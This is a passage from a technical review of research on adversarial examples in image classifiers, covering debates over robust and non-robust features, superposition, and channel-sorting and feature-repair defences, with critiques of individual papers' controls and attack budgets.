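Experiments that use only random labels deserve more caution. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. It attributes both results to non-robust features alone. Some of the accuracy probably comes from leaked robust features, although a leak of the size Goh found would not explain the 59%.

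### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations with no useful features in them at all. He starts from the observation that ordinary PGD will tend to include some. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane will probably make the picture bluer. To exclude such changes, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and added them to the attacker's loss:

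$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(f, x', t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here f is the network under attack, t is the attacker's target label, y is the correct label, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the additional networks. The first term falls as f becomes more confident in t, and the sum falls as the other ten networks become more confident in y. Making the dog bluer lowers the first term but raises the sum, because the other networks have also learned to associate blue with planes. The attack therefore favours changes that affect f but not the other networks.

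Nakkiran tested whether the perturbations also fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. He then built fixed-label sets from the perturbations and trained new networks on them. He counted how often these networks predicted the correct class of a test image and how often they predicted the class after it, which they would predict if they had learned from the visible objects in the training images.

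| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct class after training on the set | Next class after training on the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 limit of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

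His perturbations fool the attacked network 98.6% of the time, yet a network trained on them learns to classify images by the visible objects and learns almost nothing about the true classes. The mislabelled sets reveal a weakness only if a second network can learn something useful from that weakness. Even if someone extracted every non-robust feature that f shares with other networks, an attacker could still use these perturbations.

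Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50s. Training on Nakkiran's kind of perturbation gave 7.8% accuracy with fixed labels and 11.3% with random ones, compared with 33.4% and 62.0% for ordinary PGD. The random-label result is more informative because the visible objects don't predict random labels and so provide no competing signal. Even then, accuracy was little better than chance.

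However, Nakkiran's loss also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident in the correct class, so the perturbations may contain features of the target class and features of the original class that cancel them out. Crawford and colleagues accept that some useful features may still leak into these images, and they expect bugs and feature-based attacks to lie on a continuum. Either way, f responds to something that the other networks do not.

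In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues distinguish two possible worlds. In the first, networks are sensitive to directions unrelated to real images, and better training would remove the problem. In the second, networks are vulnerable because they rely on features that help them classify real images. Engstrom and colleagues claim that nobody can explain adversarial examples without the second world, so fixing bugs will not be enough. They add that Nakkiran's set fits the trend they had found across architectures, in which perturbations that transfer poorly between networks are also poor training data.

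The original team also argues that if PGD added very little non-robust information, a network trained on the fixed-label set would mainly learn the visible objects. Their network didn't, but Nakkiran's did in a replication with a limit of 8/255. He used a different architecture and ten PGD steps instead of 100, and either difference could have affected the result. The fixed-label set is good evidence that networks can learn from non-robust features despite misleading objects in the pictures, but whether they prefer those features seems to depend on the settings.

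Nakkiran also noted that an attacker who can make small changes to every training image could add the features of the next class to each one and leave the labels correct. By the symmetry of the labels, the original result implies that a network trained on these images would misclassify 43.7% of test images as the preceding class, for example cats as birds and dogs as deer.

### What happens when training removes the bugs

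Bugs can also appear in a dataset that has no vulnerable directions. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, a little noise on each pixel and the wrong label on 10% of the images. A classifier that averages the pixels would withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to give different answers for nearly identical images, which makes its output change steeply. Engstrom and colleagues note that the vulnerability disappears without label noise or overfitting, as one would expect in their first world.

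Crawford and colleagues found that bugs in CIFAR-10 networks are fragile too. They made adversarial examples with a large perturbation limit of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The network still gave ordinary PGD examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. It gave examples of Nakkiran's type that label 3.9% of the time, and gave 85.7% of them the original image's label.

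This suggested sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy. This training method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, and it tends to smooth out narrow dips in the loss. Crawford and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, using their score for an attack's effect on independently trained networks. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

| Budget per pixel value | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, sharpness-aware training | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10, ordinary | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10, sharpness-aware |
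|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The method removed many of the bugs, but this made no difference at the usual perturbation budget. With either kind of training, the smallest perturbation that changed shared features averaged 0.013 per pixel value, or about 3/255. For an adversarially trained network, it averaged 0.051, or about 13/255. This supports the original team's main claim, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can defeat an ordinary network without exploiting bugs.

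When Crawford and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 8/255, 36.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, meaning that they hardly affected other networks trained in the same way. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the figure was 0.2%. Adversarial training protects against bugs as well, and the adversarially trained network resisted 61.6% of all attacks. But a method that extracts only shared features would miss a larger share of the remaining vulnerability in robust networks, which are the ones someone might want to deploy.

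### Whether the features help other kinds of learning

So far "useful" has meant useful for predicting labels in supervised training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, consider this too lenient, since even a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images can help a network to predict labels. They propose that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels, and they tried three such methods:

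- contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, which hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in;
- diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise from images.

They built robust and non-robust sets by feature matching, much as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained a network on each set with each of four methods, including supervised training. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and measured its accuracy on real test images. A set's relative usefulness for a method is this accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on real photographs. The set's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods.

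On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the relative usefulness of the non-robust set was 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion, while the robust set scored 0.880 and 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, not real features.

At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Each non-robust image started as an unrelated photograph, and Li and colleagues limited the change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so an image labelled "dog" can still look like a truck. Training without labels does little to favour the faint added pattern over the truck, and the linear classifier must then match trucks to labels that have nothing to do with trucks. In the robust set, the visible content roughly agrees with the labels. The comparison therefore favours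 robust features even if the non-robust patterns are just as informative.

Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem. They made non-robust sets from networks that had learned without labels, and started from random noise instead of photographs. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after training on each set:

| Network used to make the set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
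|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked images | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Every set worked best for the method that had produced it. Some of the differences may come from architecture, because the masked-image network was a transformer and the diffusion network was a U-Net. But the supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNet-18s, and accuracy still fell from 60.02% to 18.71% between them.

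Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks of the same architecture. The separation was not complete, since a simplified contrastive attack, which just pushes the network's activations away from those on the original image, reduced a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 33.20%. The usual contrastive attack reduced it only to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%.

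These results don't refute Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition requires only a correlation with the label. A contrastive network can evidently also learn non-robust features that help to classify real photographs. Li and colleagues add that the training objective strongly influences which of these features a network learns. A non-robust set made from a supervised classifier may therefore be of little use for studying the weaknesses of a network trained in another way.

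### How robust the robust set is

Li and colleagues also questioned the other half of the original result, that ordinary training on the robust set produces a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had tested this mainly with PGD. AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines several attacks, so a network is less likely to appear robust only because one of them fails.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, applied AutoAttack to networks trained on a version of the robust set for CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 0.02% for a simple convolutional network and 0.98% for AlexNet. Most of the networks' apparent robustness was false, because their predictions were so confident that the usual loss was almost flat and gave a gradient attack no direction to follow. Accuracy stayed high under the part of AutoAttack that relies on this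 loss but fell under the other parts.

Li and colleagues point out that these networks had trained without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that are standard on CIFAR-10. They tested how much it matters for a ResNet-18 trained on a robust set:

| Data augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | AutoAttack, 4/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
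| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Augmentation more than doubled the robust accuracy and brought it close to the original result. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 21.85% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and the model trained with flips and crops scored 19.49% on the stricter test. Accuracy is lower at 4/255, as expected, because changing every pixel value by 4/255 amounts to an ℓ2 norm of 0.87. The original measurement therefore holds up reasonably well, but it shows only modest robustness to small perturbations.

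Networks trained without labels gained even less robustness. On a robust set made with a supervised network, contrastive training gave 0.23% robust accuracy at 4/255 and masked image modelling gave 2.73%, compared with 3.52% for supervised training.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that robust features are not enough to make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model. Crawford and colleagues blame the non-robust features that remain in the robust set. If the network trained on that set had only robust features, most attacks should exploit bugs, but at 8/255 only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. If Crawford and colleagues are right, the failure reflects the limits of feature matching as a way to build a dataset more than the limits of robust features.

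### Superposition as an alternative explanation

Both sides of this argument treat features as things a network either has or lacks, while work on superposition studies how a network stores them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a toy task in which every input is real evidence about the correct class. The inputs come in groups, one per class, and the correct answer is the class whose group has the largest sum. A linear network must compress the inputs into fewer numbers than there are classes, so the directions that represent the classes have to overlap.

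The best attack then follows from the geometry. The network computes h = W_e x and gives class c the score w_c·h. A perturbation δ raises the score of class b relative to class a by (w_b − w_a)·W_e δ. For a fixed ℓ2 norm this is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_b - w_a)$$

Each input therefore changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. If the class directions are all at right angles, only the evidence for a and b changes, and the attacker can succeed only by making b the correct answer. If they overlap, the attacker can also use the evidence for unrelated classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

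The same experiment suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs occurred in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Networks can therefore share a weakness because the data led them to similar arrangements, even though no single input is a non-robust feature. This explanation would also fit the poor transfer between training methods that Li and colleagues found, if different objectives lead to different arrangements, but that is a conjecture.

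Image classifiers follow the theory less closely. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. With two dimensions for ten classes, predictions correlated with results at 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, had a similar effect to a narrow layer. As it reduced the network's effective dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The team concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their measurements cover the output layer, and earlier layers may have to fit in more features.

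Gorton and Lewis examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a larger number of separate features. In the last stage, a clean image activated about 126 of these features on average, and a PGD example about 351. This fits their account, but they acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because nobody can vary superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

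### In the data or in the model

The correlation between a faint pattern and a label is a property of the data, but whether a small change to the image can exploit it also depends on the network. Part of the dispute comes from a definition that doesn't separate the two. Nakkiran objects that every dataset has non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. Given any robust feature, one can construct another that agrees with it on every image that could occur but has the opposite sign a tiny distance away. This second feature is useful and non-robust, even though the data have not changed. Asking which non-robust features a dataset contains is therefore not very informative, and experiments are needed to find out which ones networks learn from it.

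Those experiments suggest that the data matters substantially. Networks with different starting weights and architectures learn overlapping sets of non-robust features, and changing the training images alone changes how robust a network is. But Engstrom and colleagues themselves deny that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset, since only certain architectures might be able to learn some useful, non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues go further, arguing that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and brittle in a network where it overlaps with them. In Elimadi's toy networks, dropping the weak features also reduced superposition, which links the two views.

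Natural images offer some evidence of this interplay. *Natural Jammers* compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Only the robust network was right on 2,140 of them, and only the ordinary one on 5,002. The study transplanted the fine detail of images that had misled the ordinary network onto the coarse content of images that both networks classified correctly. The wrong label transferred in just 0.17% of cases, so the misleading detail depends on the picture around it. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the misleading images from the group, but about as many new ones took their place. Some of this turnover would occur with any images near a decision boundary, but it still makes the problem hard to regard as a fixed list of bad patterns in the dataset.

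The usefulness of these features also depends on where the images come from. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, networks trained only on the perturbations did barely better than chance on most of the datasets when the test images were noisy, blurred or compressed. On OctMNIST, a set of eye scans, corrupting the images lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 82.90% to 27.72% and an adversarially trained network's from 72.60% to 60.90%.

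Non-robust features can be meaningful, however. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish patterns unrelated to the object from small parts of it, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They found that convolutional networks learn features that correspond to these small parts, and that attackers can exploit them. A small part can be a good clue to the class and still be easy to alter while the whole animal remains recognisable. If a network builds its robust features partly from these small ones, removing the non-robust features would damage the robust ones too.

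## Splitting a network's channels into robust and non-robust

Kim, Lee and Ro's method sorts the channels of one layer of a network into a robust and a non-robust group. If the sorting is right, it locates the part of the network that an attacker exploits. The method examines the network directly, whereas training sets built from a network's features reveal what it relies on only through what a second network learns. They applied it to networks adversarially trained with a budget of 0.03 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

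### Fitting noise to each channel

The method starts from the idea that a robust feature should still lead to the right prediction when it is noisy. Kim, Lee and Ro therefore add random noise to the channels of the last convolutional layer and work out how much noise each channel can take. They base the calculation on the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a representation Z that contains as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about the input X:

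$$\max_Z\; I(Z,Y) - \beta\, I(Z,X)$$

I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable helps to predict another, and β is the weight on compression. (Information bottlenecks also appear in a form of knowledge distillation with two teachers, which is a separate technique.) Mutual information is hard to compute in a deep network, so the method minimises a substitute. For one image with correct label y, it is

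$$\min_{\sigma}\; -\log f_y(z+\sigma\cdot\varepsilon)\; +\; \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{k}\left[\frac{s_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}+\log\frac{\sigma_k^2}{s_k^2}-1\right]$$

Here z is the layer's activations on the image, ε is random noise from a normal distribution, σ_k is the size of the noise on channel k, and s_k² is the natural variance of that channel's activations. The function f_y gives the probability that the remaining layers assign to the correct label. The fit adjusts only the noise sizes, not the network's weights.

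The first term grows when noise makes the correct label less probable, so it limits the noise on channels that the prediction depends on. The second term is zero when a channel's noise variance equals its natural variance, and it grows as the noise variance rises above or falls below that value. It grows faster below. Before multiplying by β, the term is 0.81 when the noise variance is a quarter of the natural variance, and 0.32 when it is four times the natural variance.

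After 200 optimisation steps, Kim, Lee and Ro compare each channel's noise variance with the largest natural variance of any channel. Channels above this threshold form the robust group, and the rest form the non-robust group. To test one group, they set the other group's channels to zero and classify the image with the remaining layers. They repeat the fit for every image, so the same channel can be robust for one image and non-robust for another.

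Robustness here means tolerating random changes to the activations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues defined it in terms of the worst small change to the image. Networks often withstand random noise much better than an attack of the same size. A channel that the later layers ignore would also tolerate any amount of noise, even though it contributes nothing to the network's prediction.

### What the two groups predict

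Kim, Lee and Ro fitted the groups on unaltered images and then applied the same groups to the activations on the attacked versions. These are some of the accuracies they report:

| Network and dataset | Images | All channels | Robust channels | Non-robust channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
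| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | 82.56% | 98.66% | 44.67% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.63% | 96.61% | 29.44% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | Unaltered | 33.98% | 83.11% | 7.50% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 16.13% | 77.59% | 4.69% |

In VGG-16, a plain 16-layer convolutional network, the attack barely affects the robust channels but cuts the already low accuracy of the non-robust channels by two-fifths.

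In a second experiment, Kim, Lee and Ro fitted the groups on the adversarial examples themselves and kept only the successful attacks. The non-robust channels of VGG-16 predicted the same wrong label as the attacked network for 93.43% of the PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and 65.84% on Tiny-ImageNet. They conclude that non-robust features are the primary cause of adversarial examples.

Kim, Lee and Ro also generated images that strongly activate each group. The images for the non-robust group often resembled the wrong class, for example a frog when the attack had changed the network's prediction from deer to frog. They take this as evidence that people can recognise non-robust features, which are usually described as incomprehensible. But they used an adversarially trained network, and images made from the activations of such networks tend to look meaningful anyway, so the resemblance may be due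 more to the network than to the grouping.

### Whether the grouping contains the answer

The robust channels are suspiciously accurate. VGG-16 misclassifies 20.27% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but its robust channels alone misclassify only 0.13%. They must therefore correct at least 99% of the whole network's mistakes on these images, even though no attack caused those mistakes. Under PGD attacks, the robust channels are 99.38% accurate, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection is 75.28% accurate under a stronger set of attacks.

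A simpler explanation is that the grouping encodes the correct label. The fit is separate for each test image and the first term of its loss uses that label, so it can favour channels that support the correct answer and leave out those that support other answers. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, and four yes-or-no choices are enough to specify one of ten classes, so a list of robust channels could easily encode the label.

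The loss gives a further reason for suspicion. Its second term pulls each channel's noise towards that channel's own natural variance, which can't exceed the threshold. At a minimum of the loss, a channel can lie above the threshold only if the first term pushes it there, which requires that more noise on the channel make the correct label *more* probable. Random noise can have this effect because networks like VGG-16 set negative activations to zero after a convolution, so noise added before this step raises a channel's average output. On this reading, "robust" channels are those where a higher output would make the correct label more probable. But the fit may stop before it reaches a minimum, in which case some channels could lie above the threshold because their noise started there.

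This is an inference from the loss and the numbers, but Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) established the general problem in *Don't be fooled*, a study of methods that explain a model's predictions by selecting the most important parts of an input. They proved that a selection made with the true label can predict the label better than the full input does, because it can omit evidence for other labels. In their example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the selection drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain". They also proved that a selection made without the label cannot, on average, predict the label better than the full input does.

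That second proof assumes the best possible predictor given the remaining information. A real network falls short of this, so removing some channels without knowing the label could improve it a little. That alone is unlikely to raise accuracy under attack from 45% to 99%.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if labels are free of noise and there are at least as many input features as classes, a learned selector can even encode the label through its choice of a single feature to keep, whatever that feature's value. The predictor in that setting can learn the code, but the bottleneck method fixes the later layers, so any leak has to work through the support that channels already give to each class.

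A simple control to distinguish the two explanations would be to fit the noise with a randomly chosen wrong label instead of the correct one. If the "robust" channels then predict that wrong label almost every time, the grouping reflects the supplied label rather than robustness. Fitting with the network's own prediction would also help, since it removes any information that isn't available from the network. A stricter control would choose one group of channels on training images and use it for all test images.

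The 93.43% agreement on adversarial examples is open to the same objection. The whole network predicts the wrong label in every successful attack, so the figure should be compared with 100%, not with the 10% of random guessing. If the fit moves the channels that support the correct label into the robust group, the remaining channels should still predict the wrong one. A randomly chosen group of channels of the same size would be the natural comparison.

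The grouping also depends on β. When β is above 5, the non-robust channels become the more accurate group in some of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. Kim, Lee and Ro explain that robust channels are gradually classified as non-robust. This is unavoidable because a large β in the loss pulls every channel's noise back to its natural variance, so no channel can exceed the threshold. Kim, Lee and Ro chose β between 0.3 and 1 by looking at how the groups' accuracies changed with it, so part of the contrast in the table comes from tuning.

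The method fails to separate the features of ordinarily trained networks, which are the easiest to attack. Few channels count as robust, and the non-robust group is more accurate than the robust one. Kim, Lee and Ro attribute this to these networks' reliance on non-robust features, which fits the findings of Ilyas and colleagues.

### An attack aimed at the non-robust channels

Extracting the non-robust features should make it possible to attack them directly. Kim, Lee and Ro built such an attack on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. Its loss adds the ℓ2 size of the perturbation to a penalty on the scores. The new attack also rewards perturbations that make this loss more sensitive to the non-robust channels:

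$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{CW}(x+\delta, y) \;-\; \left\| i_{nr}\cdot\frac{\partial L_{CW}}{\partial z}\right\|_2$$

The vector i_nr equals 1 for non-robust channels and 0 for the others, so the last term measures the gradient through the non-robust channels alone.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained VGG-16 to 27.4%, compared with 42.0% under AutoAttack. For the WideResNet, the figures were 17.1% and 49.8%. These differences would be remarkable if the two attacks had equal budgets.

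The two attacks' perturbation limits were not equal. AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. The new attack used the Carlini–Wagner attack's settings, which Kim, Lee and Ro describe as an ℓ2 distance of 0.01. This can hardly be the norm of the whole perturbation, because the average change would then be about 0.0002 per pixel value, far too small to have this effect on a robust network. If it is the mean squared change, the typical change per value is 0.1, more than three times AutoAttack's limit. The result therefore doesn't establish that the new attack is stronger.

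The AutoAttack figures are also odd. VGG-16 had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack but 40.9% under FAB alone, which is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds, so with matching settings, accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under FAB.

A comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack is fairer, though not perfect, because that attack penalises the size of a perturbation without capping it, so an added reward for sensitivity can favour a larger one. Kim, Lee and Ro also ran versions that amplify the gradient through the robust channels or suppress it through either group. The table gives the accuracy that remained. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images.

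| Network, dataset and training | Carlini–Wagner | Amplify non-robust | Amplify robust | Suppress non-robust | Suppress robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 40.3% | 27.4% | 35.9% | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 45.5% | 17.1% | 28.9% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16, SVHN, MART | 46.4% | 16.1% | 31.6% | 66.2% | 84.9% |
| WideResNet, SVHN, MART | 42.3% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 87.7% | 91.5% |

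Amplifying the non-robust channels did more damage in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method tested, so the grouping captures some real difference. But the gap ranged from 15.5 percentage points down to 0.9. In the last row, amplifying the supposedly robust channels accounts for nearly the whole improvement over the Carlini–Wagner attack, and it beat that attack in 17 of the 18 combinations. Neither should happen if an attacker couldn't exploit those channels.

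The two columns on suppression are even harder to reconcile with the claim. If attacks mainly exploit the non-robust channels, an attack should be weaker when it has to avoid sensitivity in those channels than when it has to avoid sensitivity in the robust ones. The opposite happened in 17 of the 18 combinations. Kim, Lee and Ro see this as a sign that the robust channels are stable, but it could equally mean that attacks depend on them. Neither interpretation is firmly supported, because gradient size is only a rough measure of what an attack uses and the two groups of channels differ in size.

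### Separating and repairing activations

A defence can't use the correct label of an incoming image, so Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, train a small network to separate robust activations from non-robust ones. They use labels to train it, but at test time it receives only the activations. It scores individual activations, not whole channels, and turns the scores into a mask m with values near 1 for robust activations and near 0 for non-robust ones.

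Earlier defences had simply switched off the activations or channels they considered non-robust. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that this throws away useful information, since Ilyas and colleagues had shown that non-robust features help to predict labels. Their module therefore repairs the non-robust part f⁻ with a second small network R and adds the result to the robust part f⁺:

$$f^+ = m\, f,\qquad f^- = (1-m)\,f,\qquad \tilde f = f^+ + f^- + (1-m)\,R(f^-)$$

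The module sits near the end of the classifier, and all parts train together on adversarial examples. Two losses guide it through a small auxiliary classifier. The separation loss is

$$L_{sep} = -\log p^+_{y} - \log p^-_{y'}$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the auxiliary classifier's probabilities from the robust and the non-robust part, y is the correct label, and y′ is the wrong label that the full network finds most likely. It trains the mask to send evidence for the correct label to one side and evidence for the likeliest mistake to the other. The recalibration loss then trains R to make the repaired part predict the correct label.

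On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack, at a perturbation size of 8/255, for three kinds of adversarial training. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, balances the loss on clean images against the difference between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy, without module | Clean accuracy, with module | AutoAttack, without module | AutoAttack, with module |
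|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.02% | 81.46% | 44.11% | 46.41% |
| TRADES | 86.31% | 84.49% | 46.81% | 48.45% |
| MART | 82.73% | 83.28% | 44.27% | 46.55% |

These gains of 1.6 to 2.3 points are much smaller than the 8.57 points reported in the paper's abstract, which were measured under a 20-step PGD attack on SVHN. With standard adversarial training, the module also lowers clean accuracy by more than it raises accuracy under attack. However, it adds only about 5% to the training time.

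This method's mask does not depend on the test label, which makes it useful to compare with the bottleneck grouping. Kim, Cho and colleagues passed each part on its own to the rest of the network. Under AutoAttack, the robust part had 45.82% accuracy, slightly below the 46.41% of the complete output. The non-robust part had 28.39%, which rose to 44.52% after repair. A robust part chosen without the label therefore does about as well as the complete output, not twice as well. This is what one would expect if the bottleneck grouping's 99% came from the label, but the methods and networks differ, so the comparison cannot replace the missing control. Even the non-robust part is well above the 10% of random guessing, so the sorting is far from complete.

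In the *Supplementary Materials* (2023) to their paper, Kim, Cho and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from the sorting by replacing the learned mask with alternatives. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under each of four attacks. Standard adversarial training scored 45.51%. A random mask raised that to 46.77%, repairing all activations without sorting gave 47.60%, and the full module gave 48.34%. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on distinguishing robust from non-robust activations. Under AutoAttack, repairing all activations gave 1.36 points of the full module's 2.30-point gain.

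They also checked for the false robustness that overconfident networks produce. Accuracy fell as they gave PGD more steps and a larger budget, and reached zero when they removed the limit, as it should for a network with usable gradients. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the gain on the four-attack measure averaged only 0.67 points, compared with 2.20 on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 on Tiny-ImageNet. They suggest that such small pictures hold too little detail to distinguish similar classes such as boy and man.

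### Later modules and an independent test

Several groups have since built on the idea of repairing features. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies it to systems that combine multiple views of the same object. Its method separates clean from adversarial features in each view, corrects the adversarial ones with a small network trained to predict the label, and adds them back.

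Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, use much less machinery. Their module, A3, learns a mask m over channels but has no repair network. It adds up the size of all activations (S₁) and of those in the masked channels (S₂), and computes

$$r = \frac{\ln(1+S_2)}{\ln(1+S_1)}$$

The module then multiplies the masked channels by 1 − r and the others by r. If S₁ is 1,000 and S₂ is 100, r is 0.67, so the masked channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two-thirds. With the sign reversed, the module instead amplifies the masked channels by 1 + r and the others by 2 − r. During training, one loss trains the attenuated version to predict the correct label better than the amplified one. Another loss pulls the attenuated outputs for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified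 output. At test time, the network uses only the attenuated version.

For comparison, Gonçalves and colleagues retrained the earlier modules with their published code. They used two networks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) and three kinds of adversarial training, which makes 18 settings. Averaging their AutoAttack results over these settings gives the following changes from training without a module:

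| Module | What it does | Average change in AutoAttack accuracy, in points | Settings with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS (2021) | Suppresses non-robust channels | −1.3 | 0 of 18 |
| CIFS (2021) | Suppresses non-robust channels | −1.1 | 0 of 18 |
| Feature Separation and Recalibration (2023) | Separates and repairs activations | +0.2 | 14 of 18 |
| EMFF (2025) | Refines features by their estimated uncertainty | +1.3 | 17 of 18 |
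| FTA2C (2026) | Repairs activations and aligns them with clean ones | +0.1 | 11 of 18 |
| A3 (2026) | Rescales channels | +2.3 | 18 of 18 |

Suppressing the channels that CAS and CIFS identified as non-robust made networks less robust in every setting. This either supports the argument for repairing channels rather than removing them or means that these modules picked the wrong ones. On average, repairing channels did little better than leaving them alone. Feature Separation and Recalibration added 1.64 points to standard adversarial training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with the 2.30 originally reported. In its worst setting, a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, it lost 1.80 points. Gonçalves and colleagues were testing competitors of their own module, so a replication by another group would be welcome.

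A3 improved robust accuracy everywhere, by between 0.9 and 4.3 points, but its results also depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and standard adversarial training, it gained 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Part of the apparent robustness under PGD is therefore probably due to PGD failing to find adversarial perturbations.

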